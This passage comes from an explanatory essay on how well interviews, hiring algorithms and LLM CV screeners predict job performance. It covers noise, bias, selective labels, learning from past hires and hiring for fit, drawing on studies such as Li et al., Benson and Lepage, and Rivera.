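If interview scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, a validity of 0.42 means that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants would be the better worker about 64% of the time. For an unstructured interview, with a validity of 0.19, the figure is about 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But structured interviews don't always predict performance well. Their validity ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings, perhaps partly because some employers design their interviews more carefully than others.

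The controversy over the revision concerns range restriction, which arises because researchers usually know the performance only of people who got the job. If an employer hires only applicants with high test scores, its staff will have similar scores, and the correlation between scores and performance will look weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett and colleagues object that researchers based the size of this adjustment on studies in which employers had used the test to hire. About 80% of studies instead test current employees, whom the employer almost never hired using that test. Their scores are spread out nearly as widely as applicants' scores, so the usual adjustment is too large.

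Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that Sackett's team assumed this without checking how widely employees' scores were spread. Employers often re-examine tests they have already used for hiring, and people also move into jobs that suit them. Ones and Viswesvaran add that a deliberately conservative estimate is still biased. Sackett, Berry and colleagues answer in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* with data on a mental ability test at the centre of the dispute. The older analysis had estimated that applicants' scores were 50% more spread out than employees', but in a newer, similar set of studies the difference was 6%.

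Most of this dispute is about mental ability tests, and it matters less for choosing between structured and unstructured interviews. If the critics are right, both kinds of interview may predict better than the 2022 column suggests. The 1998 estimates also put structured interviews ahead, though by 0.13 instead of 0.23.

### Managers' ratings as the outcome to predict

Nearly all of these correlations use supervisors' opinions as the measure of job performance. Sackett and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings may leave out important parts of performance and measure something that psychologists don't understand well. The 0.42 for structured interviews therefore mostly describes how well interviewers predict supervisors' opinions. If the two share a prejudice, the interview will look more valid than it is. The same is true of a model that a vendor trains on annual reviews and tests against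 more annual reviews.

Supervisors also disagree with one another. Sackett and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis that put the reliability of overall performance ratings at 0.46 for managerial jobs and 0.61 for others. This noise hides part of any method's real accuracy, because no test can predict a supervisor's random error. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of the ratings}}.$$

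If a test's true correlation with performance is 0.50 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, a researcher will observe a correlation of 0.50 × √0.5, or about 0.35. With the reliabilities just given, the observed correlation would be about 0.34 for managers and 0.39 for other staff.

Researchers can reverse the formula to recover the true figure, so it matters what a vendor has corrected for. Campion reports that machine-learning scores predict supervisors' ratings and other outcomes about as well as mental ability tests do, at "about 0.20 uncorrected and 0.40 corrected". Correcting 0.20 for ratings with a reliability of 0.6 raises it only to 0.26. The rest of the increase presumably comes from an adjustment for range restriction, which Sackett's team disputes. An employer who compares a vendor's 0.40 with the 0.42 for structured interviews may therefore be comparing a high estimate with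 a conservative one.

The formula doesn't help with bias, because reliability measures agreement, and two supervisors who both mark women down can still agree with each other.

There is good evidence that some workplace ratings are biased against a group. *Potential and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) examined about 30,000 management-track employees of a large retail chain, where managers rated women higher than men on current performance but lower on potential. Women went on to outperform men who had received the same potential rating, so the managers had underestimated them. A vendor could train a model for this retailer on either rating, but a model trained on the potential ratings would learn to underestimate women too.

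Training treats noise and bias very differently. Suppose each employee's review is

$$y_i = p_i + b_i + e_i,$$

where $p_i$ is real performance, $b_i$ is a tilt for or against people of that kind, and $e_i$ is the reviewer's random error. A model fitted to thousands of reviews estimates the average review for people with given features. The random errors largely cancel out. The tilt doesn't cancel, provided that the model's features reveal who belongs to the disfavoured group. So the model can be less noisy than any of the reviewers it learned from and just as biased as they are on average. With 60 employees instead of several thousand, the errors don't cancel either, and the model may give weight to a feature because a few people who had it met a generous reviewer.

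Some tools learn from the opinions of people even further from the job. A vendor of video interviews may pay graders to score recordings and train its model to reproduce their scores. Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with the assessment firm Aspiring Minds in *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*. They recruited graders in the United States and India and randomly assigned them to a transcript, an audio recording or a video of the same interviews. They also used questionnaires to measure characteristics such as the graders' numeracy, trust in their own feelings and attitudes to authority. Graders sometimes differed systematically, and the researchers could correct for some of the differences if they had measured these characteristics before training the model. But an employer that buys such a tool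 probably doesn't know who the graders were. Two of the paper's five authors worked for Aspiring Minds, which also had the chance to review the paper.

### Does machine scoring remove noise?

A trained model with fixed weights avoids one kind of noise, because it gives the same answers the same score every time. Its scores don't depend on fatigue or the previous applicant. Campion writes that machine learning "is incapable of subjectivity and bias", but consistent scores can still be biased. Campion also reports that machine scores agree with human raters about as closely as the raters agree with each other, so the models have presumably picked up the raters' shared biases.

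Large language models don't necessarily meet even the narrower claim. They usually generate text with some randomness, so the same CV and instruction can yield different scores. In January and February 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and published the results in July. According to its *Technical Annex* (2026), the researchers posted ten identical adverts for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. For each job, one member of staff then applied to all ten adverts with the same CV.

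Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* (2026) reports that two hiring platforms, Talenteria and Manatal, gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria, one CV scored anywhere from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. With the cut-off of 6 that the researchers used in a later round, the same applicant could pass or fail by chance. On Manatal, a CV for the technologist job got both 55% and 78%. Some scores varied less. Another CV scored 4.57 on Talenteria every time but one, when it got 4.4. Talenteria's automatic sorting also made errors. In the round with the cut-off, it rejected only two of the several applications that scored 2.83.

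The group also tested Talenteria's automated video interviewer in 16 sessions with scripted answers, and scores for the legal officer ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. This is weaker evidence of noise because the software generated different follow-up questions from session to session and sometimes asked a question twice.

Talenteria (2026) acknowledged some variability but, echoing the vendors' general argument, responded that qualified people may also weigh the same CV differently. The figures on agreement show this is true, but nobody gave the ten copies to ten recruiters, so the tests can't establish whether recruiters or algorithms vary more. Privacy International answered that people can at least explain their reasoning, but the experiment with the switched photographs is a reason not to rely too heavily on such explanations.

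An employer can at least reduce the noise in an LLM screener cheaply, by scoring each CV twenty times and taking the average. Paying twenty recruiters to read each CV would be far too expensive. Averaging won't help when the software changes, however. Talenteria has moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to the GPT-5 family since the tests, and it releases a new version about once a month. Two people who apply for the same job a few weeks apart may therefore be scored by different versions of the software.

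Averaging also won't remove a consistent bias, and the same tests showed one. The researchers asked ChatGPT to write a second CV for each job, using the applicant's work history and the full advert. Both platforms tended to score these CVs above the ones the staff had written themselves, even though ChatGPT had left in placeholders such as "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]". On Talenteria the best score for a ChatGPT CV was 3.67 points above the worst for a human one, though comparing extremes exaggerates the typical gap. The test also can't separate AI authorship from tailoring, since ChatGPT had the advert and could repeat its wording. Talenteria says that extra matching terms can make a CV look better aligned and denies favouring AI-written CVs on purpose. The Irish Times' *What if AI prefers CVs written by AI?* (2026) also reports signs of such a preference. Whatever the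 cause, an employer who wants to know whether an applicant has a degree shouldn't be satisfied with a tool that gives higher scores to CVs with the degree left blank.

Another test shows how software can fail when it has too little discretion. Talenteria lets employers set "knockout" questions with an expected answer. The researchers asked which coding languages the applicant knew and entered "Java, C++, C#, Python, Javascript" as the expected answer. Their applicant listed Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL, and experience with AI coding tools. The platform gave the answer one star out of four and marked it "No match", citing the missing Java and C# and the extra languages. A technical recruiter would probably have seen a capable programmer who could learn the other two. Talenteria says the feature is for strict requirements such as a work permit or a licence, where discretion would be no use.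 The researchers found no such guidance on the set-up page.

### Can an LLM recognise the better CV?

A consistent score is useful only if it tracks something relevant. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of CVs in which one applicant was better by design, so that they didn't have to treat recruiters' opinions, which can also be wrong, as the right answer.

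They collected 186 job adverts and used language models to list the required and preferred qualifications in each. Then they generated a CV that met exactly the required ones. Removing one, two or three required qualifications gave a weaker version, and adding preferred ones gave a stronger version. Nine models then had to pick the better CV of a pair or abstain. The researchers also made pairs with equal qualifications, different wording and different signals of race or gender, for which the right response was to abstain. Results for five of the models show how much they differ:

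| Model | Picks the better CV, one qualification apart | Picks the better CV, three apart | Abstains when CVs are equal (software jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

The ranges arise because two different models wrote the CVs. Choosing at random would give 50% in the first two columns.

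When a model failed to pick the better CV, it usually abstained. The median model chose the weaker applicant in only 7% of its failures. This is reassuring if a person then reviews the undecided cases, but many real systems have to rank everyone. The smallest model in the table rarely abstained when the CVs were equal. Some models' output described two applicants as having the same qualifications, then gave "better formatting" as the reason for choosing one, although the formatting was similar.

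The best models in the test date from 2025, and newer and larger ones generally did better, so today's strongest models may well miss fewer differences. But employers don't necessarily use the strongest models. When Castleman and colleagues used anonymised real CVs that people had posted on Reddit instead of generated ones, the rate of correct choices fell by about nine percentage points on average.

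Castleman and colleagues call their main measure criterion validity, but it doesn't use data on job performance. A model passes if it applies the requirements in the job advert. Any sound screener must be able to do that, but a model could do it perfectly even if the requirements had little to do with the work. The study also had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether a recruiter who had already read dozens of CVs that day would notice one missing qualification.

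### Reducing subjectivity without an algorithm

The vendors are right that human hiring relies heavily on subjective evaluation, and the unstructured interview is a particularly weak benchmark. Their claim that people are at least as subjective as the tools is most plausible for noise. A fixed model has little noise, and an employer can remove most of it from an LLM's results by averaging repeated scores. The tools have no such general advantage on bias, and an LLM screener may even introduce a bias that no recruiter had, such as favouring CVs that echo the advert.

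An employer can also make its interviewers less subjective by using structured interviews, which need no software. By the 2022 estimates, structured interviews have more than twice the validity of unstructured ones, 0.42 against 0.19. Asking everyone the same questions removes one source of variation. A scoring guide limits interviewers' discretion, though it doesn't eliminate it, and gives them a standard to compare answers with besides the last candidate. Having two interviewers score separately and averaging their marks reduces the noise further. Structured interviews also have a smaller average gap between White and Black applicants' scores, at 0.23 standard deviations against 0.32 for unstructured interviews.

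Structured interviews take too long to give to every applicant when a hundred people apply, which is one reason vendors now sell interviews conducted by AI. For the first round, it may be better to compare newer hiring algorithms with the background questionnaire, which asks applicants about their past experience and scores the answers with a formula fitted to earlier employees' results. Its validity of 0.38 is close to that of the structured interview, and its low end is higher, at 0.26 against 0.18. But Sackett and colleagues note that it takes a long time to develop and needs a large validation sample. It is also effectively a hiring algorithm, and if the formula was fitted to supervisors' ratings, it has the same weakness as the newer ones.

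## Learning from a biased sample of past hires

A manager who hires ten of a hundred applicants finds out how those ten perform, but not how the other ninety would have done. Her records have the same gap, and so does the training data of any model a vendor builds from them. Managers and models therefore both learn from a biased sample, as vendors correctly point out when critics blame the software. But which of them makes worse errors depends on how many cases each has seen and whether anything ever leads them to try the kinds of applicants they have been rejecting.

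### Selective labels

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier choices determined which cases have an outcome, or label. Suppose 200 people without a degree have applied to a retailer. The retailer normally insists on a degree, but a manager made an exception for ten who impressed her in conversation, and eight of them did well. The records show an 80% success rate for staff without degrees. If she had hired all 200, perhaps 60 would have done well, or 30%. A model trained on the records has no information about the conversations, so it will give the next applicant without a degree about an 80% chance of doing well.

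Let $X$ be an applicant's recorded features, let $Y$ be 1 if the applicant would succeed in the job, and let $H$ be 1 if the employer hired the applicant. The model estimates $P(Y=1 \mid X, H=1)$, but the employer needs $P(Y=1 \mid X)$. The two are equal if, among applicants with the same recorded features, the manager's choice was unrelated to who would succeed, as it would have been if the manager had drawn the ten names from a hat. A manager who is good at spotting talent therefore leaves more misleading records than one who guesses. The model can also underrate applicants. If the only staff without degrees are relatives whom the owner felt obliged to employ, the model will underrate everyone else without a degree.

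People also use "biased data" for two different faults: having too few members of a group in the records, and having selective labels. More data helps with the first. If a retailer has hired four people from a group and two succeeded, its best estimate of the group's success rate is 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 93%. With 400 hires and 200 successes, the range narrows to between 45% and 55%. More data of the same kind doesn't fix selective labels. With 10,000 hand-picked exceptions, the model would still estimate 80%, only with a narrower range.

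The other fault is that the past decisions were themselves discriminatory, which matters most when a model predicts whom the manager hired. Such a model has a label for every applicant, because the manager accepted or rejected each one. A prejudiced manager can cause all of these faults at once by hiring few people from a group and only the outstanding ones. In Rambachan and Roth's account of bias reversal, selective labels made a model favour the group a manager had discriminated against.

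### Amazon's abandoned CV tool

The best-known hiring tool to learn from a skewed record is Amazon's. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations that rated candidates from one to five stars. The models drew on about 50,000 terms in CVs that applicants, mostly men, had sent to Amazon over ten years.

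By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring tool wasn't rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool penalised the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges, gave little weight to common programming skills, and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to be neutral towards the terms it had found, but that didn't guarantee they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

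The usual explanation, that most of the CVs came from men, is enough only for some kinds of model. If Amazon had hired women at the same rate as men, and they had done equally well, a model predicting who would be hired or who would do well would not have learned to penalise the word "women's", except by chance, however rarely it appeared. But if the models scored CVs by their resemblance to earlier ones, as some models trained to recognise current employees do, the word's rarity would have been enough. Dastin doesn't report what outcome the models predicted, so we can't tell from this case which fault was to blame.

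The Amazon case is also weak evidence about whether software is worse than people, because Dastin's report gives no figures on how Amazon's recruiters treated the same CVs. The tool also had a more basic defect, since Dastin's sources said it often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and returned results almost at random.

### How one bad experience can last

Managers also learn from the people they have hired, usually far fewer than a hiring algorithm learns from. *Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage, 2024) models how this can mislead even unprejudiced employers, who are unsure how productive one of two groups is and find out only by hiring from it. An employer whose first hires from the group do unusually well becomes too optimistic, hires more people from it, and learns that they are about average. An employer whose first hires do badly becomes too pessimistic and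 stops hiring from the group, so never discovers the mistake.

A small calculation shows how often this could happen. Suppose 60% of a group's members succeed in a job, and each employer tries two of them:

| First two hires | Share of employers | Success rate they have seen | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 36% | 100% | They hire more and come down towards 60% |
| One succeeds | 48% | 50% | They hire more and come up towards 60% |
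| Both fail | 16% | 0% | They stop, and stay at 0% |

After two hires each, employers' beliefs are correct on average, since 0.36 × 100% + 0.48 × 50% is 60%. Once the first two sets of employers have learned the true rate, the average belief falls to 0.84 × 60%, or about 50%. Employers now underrate the group on average, even though none of them started out biased. The example is simplified, because some employers would hire from the group a third time, and others would give up after a later run of failures. An employer can have the same bad luck with a majority group, but will probably have to keep hiring from it because it supplies most of the applicants.

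Lepage's *Online Appendix for "Experience-based Discrimination"* reports simulations in which 10,000 employers chose among 10,000 workers. A quarter of the workers came from a group less familiar to employers, and the two groups were equally productive on average. Employers who kept hiring from the less familiar group learned to judge it accurately, but the others stayed too pessimistic. The group's wage settled below the majority's, even though its members could work for the employers who judged them accurately.

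Lepage also tested the idea with people he recruited online. In the main version, 297 participants had 15 turns at hiring a worker from group A or group B, and earned more for workers who had solved more letter puzzles. Participants whose first hire from B beat group A's average of nine puzzles made about 0.7 more hires from B afterwards, and those whose first hire fell short made about 0.6 fewer. The average was around five such hires. Participants also changed their minds more sharply than the evidence warranted. In another version, they received a bonus worth as much as two solved puzzles for every hire from B, and how well the first hire happened to do no longer had this effect on later hires.

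The stakes were small, about $3 for 15 minutes, and participants had little information besides group membership. A manager who also has a CV and an interview to consider might rely on group membership much less.

### Managers at a large retailer

Benson and Lepage (2025), in *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, looked for the same pattern in the personnel records of a very large US retailer from 2009 to 2016. They followed 7,615 new managers, who together hired 138,323 Black and White workers into permanent jobs. Managers hired 18 people on average, but the median was seven. When a manager had a vacancy, HR sent a shortlist drawn from a common pool, and the manager chose from it. Workers didn't apply to a particular manager.

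Benson and Lepage count a hire as a bad experience if the worker quit or was dismissed within three months, and as a good one if the worker stayed for a year. Black and White workers had similar results on these measures. In a typical round of hiring, 21% of Black workers and 19% of White workers left within three months. Benson and Lepage then compared managers within the same store, adjusting for the date and for differences between workers, such as age and full-time status.

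When a new manager's first Black hires left early, the Black share of that manager's later hires fell by about 14% over the next three rounds of hiring and by about 5% over the three after that, a total of roughly 12 to 15 months. A bad start with White hires had no clear effect on the racial mix, and neither did a good start with Black hires. In the round right after a good experience with Black hires, however, the Black share rose by 2 percentage points, compared with a fall of 3.5 points after a bad one.

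Overall, Benson and Lepage estimate that managers' first experiences reduce their later hiring of Black workers by 7.3%, or about 1,000 people a year at this company. That total is much less certain than the pattern behind it, with a standard error of 5.7 points, so the true figure could be close to zero or nearly twice as large.

The records don't fit well with the idea that some managers were prejudiced from the start, and both drove out their Black staff and avoided hiring more. Such managers would have kept losing Black hires, but managers who had had bad experiences with Black hires had fewer such experiences later, as one would expect if they had begun to demand more of Black applicants. Managers who took unusually long to make their first Black hire were also no more likely to lose that person quickly. Still, this isn't an experiment, and nobody asked the managers what they believed.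 Length of service is a rough measure of a good hire, and more than 85% of the retailer's new staff left their original post within a year, so its managers had an unusual number of early disappointments.

### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

Like a manager, a model can be misled by a biased sample of past hires, but its designers can also build in a way to avoid this. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compares two ways of choosing whom to interview, both starting from an ordinary screening model.

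The ordinary model uses supervised learning, meaning that it learns from past cases whose outcomes are known. In its static form, the vendor trains it once and the employer keeps interviewing whoever scores highest. An updated version also learns from the results of each new batch of interviews, which corrects some mistakes. If the model overrates a type of applicant, the employer interviews many of them and their poor results lower the estimate. But if it underrates a type, the employer interviews hardly any, so the estimate has little chance to rise. Lepage's employers correct their mistakes in the same one-sided way.

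The alternative scores an applicant with features $x$ as

$$\text{score}(x) = \hat{q}(x) + \alpha B(x).$$

Here $\hat{q}(x)$ is the estimated quality, $B(x)$ measures uncertainty, and $\alpha$ is the weight on uncertainty, which Li and colleagues set at 1.96. Computer scientists call this an upper confidence bound, because it ranks people by the most optimistic estimate that the data reasonably allow. The exact form is

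$$B(x) = \sqrt{(x-\bar{x})^\top V^{-1}(x-\bar{x})},$$

where $\bar{x}$ holds the average features and $V$ records how much each feature varies, and varies together with others, in the training data. An applicant gets a large bonus for being unlike the people the model has already learned about. With a single rare yes-or-no feature, the bonus for having it is roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of people in the training data who share it. It is about 0.5 when there are four such people and 0.1 when there are a hundred.

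Suppose a conventional applicant has an estimated quality of 0.30 with an uncertainty of 0.02, and an unusual applicant has an estimate of 0.25 with an uncertainty of 0.10. An ordinary model ranks the conventional applicant first. Adding a bonus of twice the uncertainty raises their scores to 0.34 and 0.45, so the unusual applicant gets the interview. If the employer then interviews many people like the unusual applicant and the estimate stays at 0.25, the uncertainty might fall to 0.02. The unusual applicant's score would then be 0.29, and the conventional applicant would rank first again. The bonus helps unfamiliar applicants get interviews at first, but their later ranking depends on how well they do.

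Li and colleagues tried this on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company, submitted between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their online applications, and the company hired about one in ten of those it interviewed. The researchers defined quality as the chance that an applicant, if interviewed, would receive and accept an offer. They trained a model on 2,617 people the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then ran the updated model and the bonus rule on the 39,947 later applications. Each method picked as many people as the recruiters had.

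The obstacle was, once again, selective labels. When an algorithm chose somebody the recruiters had rejected, nobody knew how the interview would have gone. The researchers got round this in three ways:

- They looked only at applicants who did get interviews. They estimated how strongly the recruiters had favoured each type of applicant and compared that with the algorithms' scores. Taking the top half by each ranking, the company hired about 7% of the people whom only the recruiters' ranking favoured, and 17% of those whom only the updated model favoured.
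- They gave extra weight to interviewees who resembled the algorithms' choices. If recruiters interviewed one in twenty applicants of some type, each of those interviewees stood in for twenty. This works only if recruiters weren't picking out the best of each type by using information that the researchers lacked.
- They used the fact that the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were more lenient than others. Some applicants got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter, and the researchers compared how those with high and low algorithm scores had fared.

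The second method gives the headline figures for quality, while the demographic figures need no such estimate, because the company recorded the race and sex of all applicants:

| Who chooses | Estimated share hired after interview | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Updated supervised model | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Model with uncertainty bonus | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

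About 13% of the applicants were Black or Hispanic. The ordinary model, even with regular updates, found far more people whom the company would hire than recruiters did, but it cut the already low share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. An employer told only about the hiring gain would think the vendors had proved their case. The bonus rule gave up a little of that gain but more than doubled the recruiters' share of Black and Hispanic interviewees.

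The algorithm could use race as an input, which may be legally risky. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and sex from the inputs, the share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the estimated quality dropped only slightly. Forcing the supervised model to match the racial mix of the applicants did much worse, with an estimated hire rate of about 10%. The researchers think this was because the quota applied within each batch of a hundred applicants, whether or not that batch contained strong minority candidates.

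The gap in quality is less certain. The 27% and 32% figures depend on recruiters having no useful private information. That is plausible, since they never met the applicants and saw mostly what the researchers saw, and the applicants chosen by the strictest recruiters did no better at interview than those chosen by the most lenient. But the comparison between lenient and strict recruiters, which relies least on this assumption, gives much smaller differences. Among the borderline applicants, the company hired 8.5% of those with high scores under the bonus rule and 6.3% of those with low scores, a difference well within the margin of error.

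The definition of quality also relies on the final judgment of the company's interviewers, including any prejudices they had. The researchers had job performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period, too few to train an algorithm on. In that small sample, the applicants recruiters had most wanted to interview were, if anything, less likely to earn top ratings.

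The study can't show much learning either. It was retrospective, so the algorithms could learn only about people whom the recruiters had also chosen, and neither algorithm improved noticeably over 16 months. To see what more time might do, Li and colleagues simulated a steady rise in the quality of Black applicants. The bonus rule detected the change quickly, while the ordinary model took much longer because it initially chose so few Black applicants. In simulations where a minority group's quality fell, the bonus rule came to choose far fewer of its members.

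### Managers and models as learners

The software has the advantage in sample size. The median manager at the retailer made seven hires, while the model at the Fortune 500 company learned from 2,617 interviews. Seven people, whatever their race, are too few to justify any conclusion about a group. But a large sample only reduces errors due to chance, not bias from selective labels, and an employer with 60 staff can't give a model a large sample anyway.

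Managers' reactions to a recent bad experience fade, and at the retailer most of the effect had gone after about seven months. A static model doesn't overreact to last month's resignation, but it will keep using a pattern from 2017 until somebody retrains it.

Neither managers nor ordinary models explore on purpose, but managers do it by accident because they are inconsistent. When one recruiter passes an applicant whom another would have rejected, the company learns something it would otherwise have missed. Li and colleagues' second method relied on this inconsistency, since every applicant the algorithms chose had at least some chance of an interview with the actual recruiters. The economist Bo Cowgill has argued that a similar inconsistency allows a model trained on people's decisions to overcome their bias. A fixed model with a strict cut-off gives no chance to the types of applicant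 it scores poorly. If an employer replaces its recruiters with such a model, its decisions become consistent, but it loses the evidence that could have exposed the model's mistakes. An LLM screener that has no data on the employer's hires avoids the problem of selective labels, but it also gets no feedback from those hires.

Software is easier to correct in principle, because an engineer can add a bonus for uncertainty to a model and test it on old applications before anyone relies on it. Managers at the retailer didn't seem to learn even from colleagues in the same store, whose past experiences had no detectable effect on whom they hired. Benson and Lepage calculate that if the four or five managers in a typical store pooled their first experiences, the chance that all the Black hires among them had left early would drop from 20–25% to below 1%. They suggest hiring algorithms as one way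 to pool this information. Centralised hiring could also do it, as could a monthly meeting at which managers compared notes, provided they were willing to trust one another's results over their own.

### Whether employers correct one another

If one retailer wrongly stops hiring from a group, a rival might hire its members, do well and set an example. In the calculation with two hires each, 84% of employers end up with a roughly accurate view of the group. Applicants rejected by the other 16% can apply to these employers, but the mistaken employers can learn from their rivals' success only if they hear about it.

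Komiyama and Noda (2021), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, model a market in which firms hire one worker each, in turn, and every firm can see the characteristics of all earlier candidates and the performance of everyone hired. The firms are unprejudiced, and the groups are equally skilled. But a qualification or a reference may mean something different for each group, so firms estimate a separate formula for each. Early on, they have few records for the minority and may underestimate its members by chance. Minority candidates then rarely look like the best choice, so firms rarely hire them, and the shared records lack the data to correct the error. Komiyama and Noda call this perpetual underestimation.

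They measure the damage by regret, the total skill that firms lose by not always choosing the best candidate. When the groups are the same size, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of firms, $\sqrt{N}$. Going from 100 firms to 10,000 multiplies the total loss by about ten, so the loss per firm falls to a tenth. When one group is smaller, the expected loss grows in proportion to $N$, so the average loss per firm doesn't fall as more firms hire. Even a slight imbalance often has this effect. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, a 2022 survey, compares the result to a "learning trap" that Che, Kim and Zhong found in markets where users share ratings and recommendations.

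So sharing records protects employers from their own small samples, but not from a mistake they all make. A firm bears the whole risk of trying an unfamiliar candidate, while most of what it learns benefits the firms that come later. Komiyama and Noda's main remedy is a subsidy for hiring workers about whom the records are uncertain. The subsidy stops once there are enough data, and its total cost hardly rises with the number of firms. They also consider the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority finalist for each job. It gives underrated candidates a chance to show more than is on their CV, but it can also take an interview away from a stronger majority candidate, so they prefer it as a temporary measure.

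Real firms hire more than once, and a vendor that serves hundreds of them could offset much of its losses from experimenting by using the results for all its clients. That would give it an advantage over separate managers with seven hires each. But Li and colleagues searched industry surveys and found no report of any firm using an algorithm that experiments in this way.

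## Hiring for fit

Many employers keep hiring the kind of people they already have, and some do it on purpose and call it hiring for fit. The phrase covers good reasons as well as bad ones. A recruiter who rejects an applicant as a poor fit may mean that the applicant can't do the work, disagrees with how the firm treats its customers, or would bore her colleagues.

### Fit with a job, an organisation or its people

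*Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005) pooled 172 studies of fit. In their account, a person can fit a job because her abilities meet its demands or because it meets her needs. A nurse who can cope with night shifts and also prefers them fits in both ways. Fit with an organisation usually means shared values.

They also distinguish between candidates who resemble the current staff and candidates who fill a gap. Five engineers who all write badly may gain more from a sixth who writes well than from another like themselves.

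We can distinguish plain similarity from the other kinds of fit by imagining that the employer replaced all its staff but kept the same jobs, rules and aims. An applicant who would still fit matches the job or the organisation, while one who wouldn't only resembles the previous staff.

A shared sport fails this test. If the new staff don't play squash, an applicant's ability to play is no longer a reason to hire them, unless the job is coaching squash.

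A shared working style is harder to classify. A newsroom with hourly deadlines needs people who decide quickly, whoever else works there, so quickness is part of fit with the job. But if the staff of an insurance office just like to settle things in conversation, an applicant who writes everything down can still fit the job without matching their habits, and might even supply records the office lacks.

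Commitment to a mission is a reasonable criterion for fit, because an organisation such as a hospice charity keeps its aims when its staff change. It matters more for a fundraiser than for a payroll clerk. It is also hard to observe, and an interviewer may look for the kind of volunteering she once did herself, which measures how similar the candidate is to her.

### Fit at elite firms

In *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, Rivera (2012) studied how interviewers judge fit. Between 2006 and 2008 she interviewed 120 people who hired for top investment banks, law firms and management consultancies, 40 from each industry. She asked those who screened CVs to assess invented candidates aloud. She also spent nine months as an unpaid intern in one firm's recruiting department. The firm didn't let her sit in on interviews, but she questioned interviewers afterwards and attended the meetings where they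 chose whom to hire.

These firms made fit an official criterion, and 60% of the people Rivera interviewed ranked it as the most important thing they looked for in a job interview. By fit they usually meant how people spend their time outside the office, which Rivera calls play styles, rather than how they work. About four-fifths used some version of an airport test, asking themselves whether they would enjoy being stranded with the applicant.

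An invented candidate, Blake, had acceptable grades, relevant work experience and a background in lacrosse, squash and rowing. A hiring manager at a law firm that saw itself as scrappy rejected him because of the sports. An HR manager at a more patrician bank chose him for them, expecting him to get on well with another squash player on the trading floor. A lawyer at a third firm said he usually passed over anyone with a strong outside passion because, he said, his colleagues were "kind of" boring.

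Similarity also affected how interviewers judged ability. A consultant who had been a college athlete ranked two athletes above candidates with higher grades, degrees from more prestigious universities and relevant experience. Other interviewers judged an applicant's interest in the firm by whether her reasons for applying matched their own. One banker admitted that when he got on very well with a candidate, he skipped the numerical questions to avoid watching them struggle.

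At the law firms, where new hires did the least teamwork, 75% of evaluators ranked fit first. The share was 65% at the banks and 40% at the consultancies, where new hires did the most teamwork, so the sociability of the work does not explain the differences. The consultancies also gave each applicant a business problem to solve, so interviewers had something besides fit to judge. As with structured interviews in general, the better method reduced the role of personal taste but did not remove it.

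Rivera concludes that hiring at these firms was partly cultural matching, and that concerns about shared culture often outweighed those about productivity alone. The firm she observed hired women and minority applicants at higher rates than men and white applicants, and she doesn't think similarity was simply a cover for preferring white men. She worries more about class, because the favoured pastimes often take years of parents' money and time.

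Her evidence comes from unusually selective employers, whose applicants had mostly been through elite universities already. The invented candidates differed in too many ways for a proper experiment, and she didn't measure how well the people hired later performed. The firms did have a business reason for hiring for fit, because most new hires left within four years and managers expected people who fitted in to stay longer.

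### Does fit predict performance or staying?

The managers' expectation is partly right. Kristof-Brown and colleagues give these average correlations, where a negative figure for quitting means that people who fit are less likely to go:

| Outcome | Fit with the job | Fit with the organisation | Fit with the work group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Commitment to the organisation | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
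| Intention to quit | −0.46 | −0.35 | −0.22 |
| Actually leaving | −0.08 | −0.14 | no estimate |
| Overall performance | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The case for fit is strongest on how people feel about their work. The correlation between fit with the organisation and satisfaction fell only from 0.45 to 0.39 when researchers measured the two at different times, which suggests that the link is not simply due to contented employees giving cheerful answers to every question. A match in values has a correlation of 0.51 with satisfaction, compared with 0.08 for a match in personality, though the personality figure comes from just 548 people.

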